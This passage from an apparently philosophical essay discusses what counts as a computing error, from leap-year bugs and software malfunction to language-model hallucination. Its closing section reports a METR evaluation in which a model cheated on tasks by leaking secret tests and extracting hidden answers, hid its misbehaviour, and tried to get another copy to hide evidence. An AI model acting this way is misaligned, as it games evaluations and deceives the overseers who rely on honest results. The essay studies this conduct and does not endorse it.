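- *Failures* are errors in carrying out a correct idea. The specification gives the full rule, but the programmer's procedure omits the part about 400, so the program rejects 2000.
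- *Slips* are errors in writing the code, such as typing 40 for 400, which makes 1800 a leap year. Programming tools catch many slips, but not this one, since 40 is as legitimate a number as 400.
- *Operational malfunctions* are hardware failures. A memory chip changes a digit while the program is running.

Only the last of these is an error of functioning in Turing's sense. In the other three, a person got something wrong before the machine did anything, so "mistake" refers to what the person did.

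In *Mechanistic miscomputation*, a reply to Fresco and Primiero, Dewhurst argues that design errors aren't miscomputations. He holds that if a computing mechanism is physically working as it should, an outsider's error, such as a programmer's, can't make it miscompute. On this view, the machine that rejects 2000 has computed correctly, but the programmer gave it the wrong thing to compute.

Dewhurst is right that the machine hasn't broken down. But working "as it should" also needs a standard, and it is hard to define one without referring to the designers. In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium processor discovered that it gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, because a table built into the chip lacked some entries. Every chip had this gap because it was in Intel's layout. If the layout sets the standard, those chips didn't miscompute, which few of their owners would have accepted.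 If the standard is that the circuit should divide, then the designers' purpose sets it, and there seems to be no good reason why a programmer's purpose can't set the standard for a program. Kripke's argument about machines raised the same problem.

### Can a copy of a program be broken?

People commonly say that software has malfunctioned while the computer itself is fine. The philosopher Jerome Wakefield relies on this in the debate over whether every mental disorder is a brain disorder. In a passage that Fagerberg (2022) quotes, he grants that every software malfunction can be described in terms of hardware, but denies that it has to be a hardware malfunction.

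Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) conclude in *On malfunctioning software* that, strictly speaking, software can't malfunction. They distinguish two ways in which things malfunction. A thing dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of its type, like a car's starter motor that has lost a few teeth. It misfunctions if it can do its job but has a harmful side effect, like a film camera that takes good pictures but gets hot enough to burn the photographer. Their account of misfunction builds on Franssen's idea that a defect gives people a reason not to use a thing, but they add that the side effect must be avoidable. A squealing car therefore misfunctions, but a polluting car doesn't as long as no comparable car runs cleanly. They expect this judgment about polluting cars to change as cleaner cars become common.

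They then apply the distinction to software:

- One starter motor can be worse than another because its teeth have worn away. All copies of a program contain the same instructions, so no copy can do its job less well than the others unless the hardware is to blame.
- For the same reason, no copy can have a side effect that normal copies lack.
- A whole product can misfunction, but only by comparison with another one for the same job. Suppose a word processor restarts whenever somebody switches from English to Hebrew and indents the text, and a rival product doesn't. Even then, they trace the trouble to an error in its design.

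Floridi and colleagues go too far with one example, in which a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but accidentally writes one that adds them. They hold that, strictly speaking, one should judge the program against addition, which it performs correctly. But if the standard for a program were whatever its code does, no program could ever fall short of it, just as no entry in Wittgenstein's diary could be wrong. Like the bread knife whose teeth are too coarse, the program is badly designed, even if one prefers not to say that it malfunctions.

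Floridi and colleagues' claim about copies also has a counterexample. They consider a scratched disc that corrupts one of a program's instructions, and suggest that the hardware is to blame. But suppose the owner copies the damaged file to a new disc and runs it on a different computer. The new disc, the computer and the program's design are all sound, yet this copy still crashes when other people's copies don't. Floridi and colleagues could answer that the damaged file is no longer a copy of the program. Davies argued similarly about hearts that can't pump, but the argument is no more convincing here, since the owner could tell the shop that her copy was corrupt and be understood.

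de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, attack a different part of the argument. They think it presupposes that software is self-contained and that its creators completely control how machines behave when running it. Modern systems are too complicated for either to be true, and there is often no single answer to what failed or who could have foreseen it. A standard example is an update to the online game *EVE Online*, which in 2008 stopped thousands of computers from starting. The update used a file called boot.ini, a name that the operating system was already using for the file that told the computer how to start. Floridi and colleagues put this down to a design error in the game. According to Buda and colleagues, de Haas and Houkes hold that the operating system should also have refused the request to delete its file. Buda and colleagues complain that this only shifts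 some of the blame to other engineers. That is true, but it doesn't rescue the original claim, since neither program had to fail when it was running without the other.

A stock trading accident supports de Haas and Houkes more clearly. *Miscomputation in software* (Petricek 2017) describes how the American trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in under 45 minutes in August 2012. The firm had removed some old code from its software and reused the setting that had switched that code on. It installed the new version on all but one server. When it turned the setting on, the updated servers ran the new routine, but the remaining server ran the old code and sent out millions of wrong trades. The trouble came from running the two versions together, which neither was designed for. No hardware had failed, and the old program had followed its design.

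### When Russia became Mordor

Petricek's paper is mostly a dialogue between a teacher and pupils who disagree about what programming is. They discuss a case from January 2016, when Google Translate began translating the Ukrainian word for Russia as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*, and the name of the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, as "sad little horse". The system had picked up these translations from text containing terms that some Ukrainians used after Russia annexed Crimea, and nobody at Google had chosen them.

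One pupil denies that this was a real error, because the program followed its learning algorithm. Another replies that Google surely hadn't asked for a program that repeats whatever is on the Ukrainian internet. A third suggests that the true specification was "do a good and accurate translation", which the first pupil dismisses as a marketing slogan.

The dismissal is hasty because even a vague purpose can set a standard. "Slices bread" is vague too, but a knife that tears the loaf falls short of it. The first pupil is right that the algorithm ran correctly, but someone who wants to know what a Ukrainian newspaper reported about a minister still has a bad translation.

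Another proposal in the dialogue is to look at how Google fixed the problem. If it changed the algorithm, the error was a mistake in Fresco and Primiero's sense. If it only removed some text from the training data, and that data counts as an input, the error was neither a mistake nor a failure. One of the pupils rightly finds it strange that the nature of an error should depend on its later repair. Google might have had both remedies available and chosen the cheaper one, and the bad translation would have been the same either way.

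The pupils also notice that people often learn what their specification should have included only when something goes wrong. Buda and colleagues build this into their definition of miscomputation, which covers a use of a program only if the specification explicitly forbids it, so unforeseen uses are not errors. This suits the case of Tatsuo Horiuchi, a Japanese pensioner who began making paintings with the drawing tools in Excel, a spreadsheet program, in 2000. It fits less well with the ILOVEYOU virus, which spread by email that same year, stole passwords and overwrote files. On this definition, only the later victims suffered a miscomputation, because nobody had yet excluded this use when the virus reached the first ones. The first victims' computers did carry out a criminal's instructions correctly, as a defender of the definition could say, but they failed from the first day to serve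 their owners' purposes, which were also a standard.

### The engineers' definitions

Engineers have tried to fix their vocabulary. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering--Vocabulary* (2017), numbered 24765, collects the terms that different standards use. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, restates three of its definitions roughly as follows:

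- An *error* is a human action that produces an incorrect result, or an erroneous state of the system.
- A *fault* is the manifestation of an error in the software.
- A *failure* is the end of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform it within specified limits. A system can fail when it encounters a fault.

At Knight Capital, the error was leaving one server out of the update, the fault was the old code that a reused setting could trigger on that server, and the failure was the wrong trades.

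"Fault" and "error" mean something different in everyday speech than in software engineering. Someone who asks "Whose fault was it?" wants to know whom to blame, while engineers use "fault" to mean a defect in the software. People who speak of a computer error usually mean a wrong result and aren't thinking of a human action behind it. A software fault may never lead to a failure. For example, a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year has a fault, but it gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, so it could run for decades without failing.

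Engineers don't all use the words the same way either. A slide from a University of Washington course uses "error" only for the human mistake, "defect" for the bad code, and "fault" for an incorrect internal state of the running program. A manual by the software firm Squoring cites the same ISO vocabulary for another definition of "error", the difference between a computed value and the "true, specified, or theoretically correct value". These values can differ. If a specification wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, a program that follows it has no error relative to the specified value but has one relative to the true value.

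Khlaaf adds that safety engineers must also worry about systems that do harm while meeting their specifications, as the X-ray hair remover did. She also explains why methods for assessing hardware don't carry over to software. Engineers can estimate how often a hardware component will fail at random, but a software failure has a definite cause and will recur until somebody changes the design or whatever else produced it. To this extent, Floridi and colleagues are right that software doesn't go wrong the way a worn knife does.

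### A wrong birthday

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. A training program adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model predicts text well, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. Buda and colleagues therefore distinguish the training data, the training program and the learned model. They argue that the learned model, unlike an ordinary program, has no functional specification of its own, because what it does emerges from training.

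When a model produces a plausible falsehood, people often say it is hallucinating. Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and three colleagues give an example in their September 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, one of them 3 July. His birthday is in the autumn. Whether "3 July" was an error depends on the standard one applies.

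Nothing suggests that the hardware was at fault. Getting three different dates does not indicate a breakdown, because such programs usually choose at random among likely continuations. Turing had already described computers with an instruction equivalent to throwing a die. A damaged memory chip that changed the output would have caused an error of functioning, even if the resulting date happened to be right.

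The date may not be an error by the standard of the training objective either. In the first stage of training, the objective is to give high probability to text like the training data. Birthdays follow no pattern that would let a model work out one it has never seen or has seen only once. Kalai and his colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. More generally, they show that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether statements are valid. A program that always answered "I don't know" would avoid falsehoods, but it would predict ordinary text very badly.

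Later training and testing can make guessing worthwhile. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has about one chance in 365 of being right, so on average it scores slightly higher than "I don't know". By this standard, "3 July" was the more sensible answer.

Kalai and his colleagues propose instructing the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90 per cent. A random birthday would then lose almost nine points on average, so the change in marking turns the same output from a good answer into a bad one.

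Even if Buda and colleagues are right that the learned model has no specification, a developer can set a further standard by stating how the finished product should behave. Suppose the developer promises that the model will say when it doesn't know something. Then "3 July" is an error, because the developer set this standard, just as the knife-maker set one by printing "cuts frozen food" on the box. Guessing the right date by luck would also break the promise.

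Whether an answer counts as an error can also depend on the user's purpose. The model's answer would mislead somebody who wants to send Kalai a birthday card, but a novelist who needs a birthday for a minor character could use 3 July. Kalai told the model to answer only if it knew, so the answer also went against the instruction. Buda and colleagues call this an instruction miscomputation. When they asked an image generator for a person holding a knife, it produced cartoon men with wooden spoons, and in one picture a tomato. They suspect that measures against violent and biased images caused this. When they added "in the kitchen" to the request, the generator produced realistic people with knives.

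The claim that Kalai's birthday is 3 July is false, so it is an error of conclusion in Turing's sense, however anyone trained or scored the model. This assumes that we read the output as a claim about Kalai. The novelist doesn't read it that way, so for her there is no false claim.

An answer can be true but reached for a bad reason. Buda and colleagues describe a program that learned to tell wolves from dogs by detecting snow, because many of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It classified many pictures correctly, but they call this an error of justification. A model that guessed Kalai's birthday correctly would similarly have a true answer without a good reason for it.

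### Is it the model's own mistake?

The falsehood of "3 July" doesn't show that the model itself made a mistake. The word "hallucination" suggests a mind that seems to perceive what isn't there. Tembine (2025), in *Machine Mirages*, doubts that such words apply to a machine without consciousness, a body or intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). He surveys a large literature that proposes replacements such as "confabulation" and "bullshit", and finds no agreed definitions. He proposes "machine mirage" for output that looks plausible but departs from truth, intention, causality or coherence. This term doesn't suggest a mind, but it again combines standards that can conflict. For example, if someone asks for a map of London and gets an accurate map of Paris, the map departs from their intention but contains nothing false.

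In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue instead that advanced language models understand, believe, want and intend things. They start from ordinary observations, such as that a model answers questions and makes suggestions, and take these descriptions literally. They argue that answering a question implies knowing something, knowing implies believing, and acting implies intending. They don't count hallucinations as evidence against their view, because people also say false things and nobody concludes that people have no minds.

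Cappelen and Dever are right that hallucinations don't show that a model has no beliefs, since only something with beliefs can have false ones. Their starting point is more doubtful. People also say that a clock tells the time, and it doesn't follow that the clock knows the time. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a model does far more than a clock, since it can respond to objections and explain its answer. This makes the comparison with people much more reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether "answers" means the same thing for models and people.

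Even if a model does have beliefs, "3 July" may not have been a mistake. Three different dates in three attempts look more like guesses than a settled false belief. Kalai and his colleagues compare such guesses to those of a pupil who writes something down because a blank scores nothing. The pupil's answer is wrong, but guessing wasn't a mistake under that marking scheme. And if the critics who call such output "bullshit" are right that it is produced without regard for truth, the falsehood isn't a failed attempt at truth.

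The case for calling a mistake the model's own is stronger when the model uses its own output. Suppose a model running a travel-booking program writes down the wrong date for a conference and then books flights for that date. The date guides later steps that succeed only if it is correct, as the toad's brain state guides its snapping. This looks like misrepresentation within the system, even if the system doesn't understand what a conference is. But the toad goes hungry when it snaps at cardboard, whereas the traveller is the one who misses the conference, so the standard for success still seems to come from her.

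### Eleven hours or 270

Models that carry out long tasks can also reach the right result by forbidden means, and someone must then decide whether that counts as success. In June 2026 the research group METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a set of software tasks to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model runs.

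METR found more cheating in one model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task rules out, to get a better score. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

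METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate to over 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Both calculations use the same model and the same attempts. METR regards neither figure as a robust measurement. It concluded from the model's other test scores and the longer trend that the model was not far ahead of others of its time. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions.

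Counting cheating as failure is awkward because an engineer who can't write a program and one who steals the answer both fail to hand in honest work, but only the first has shown a lack of ability. The lower figure counts both inability and cheating as failure, though the model may have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on. The higher figure overcorrects by crediting the model with solving problems when it had only found the answers.

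Cheating is also not obviously a mistake on the model's part. If the model was pursuing a high score, the exploit worked. METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI's incidents included attempts to instruct another copy to hide evidence. People who think models have goals can cite such behaviour, since it is easier to predict if we assume the model is pursuing something. A sceptic can answer that training rewarded whatever raised the score, which would produce the same behaviour. On either view, the model broke the task's rules, and METR could establish that without deciding whether the model had goals.

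METR also tried excluding the cheating attempts. This gave an estimate of 71 hours, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.
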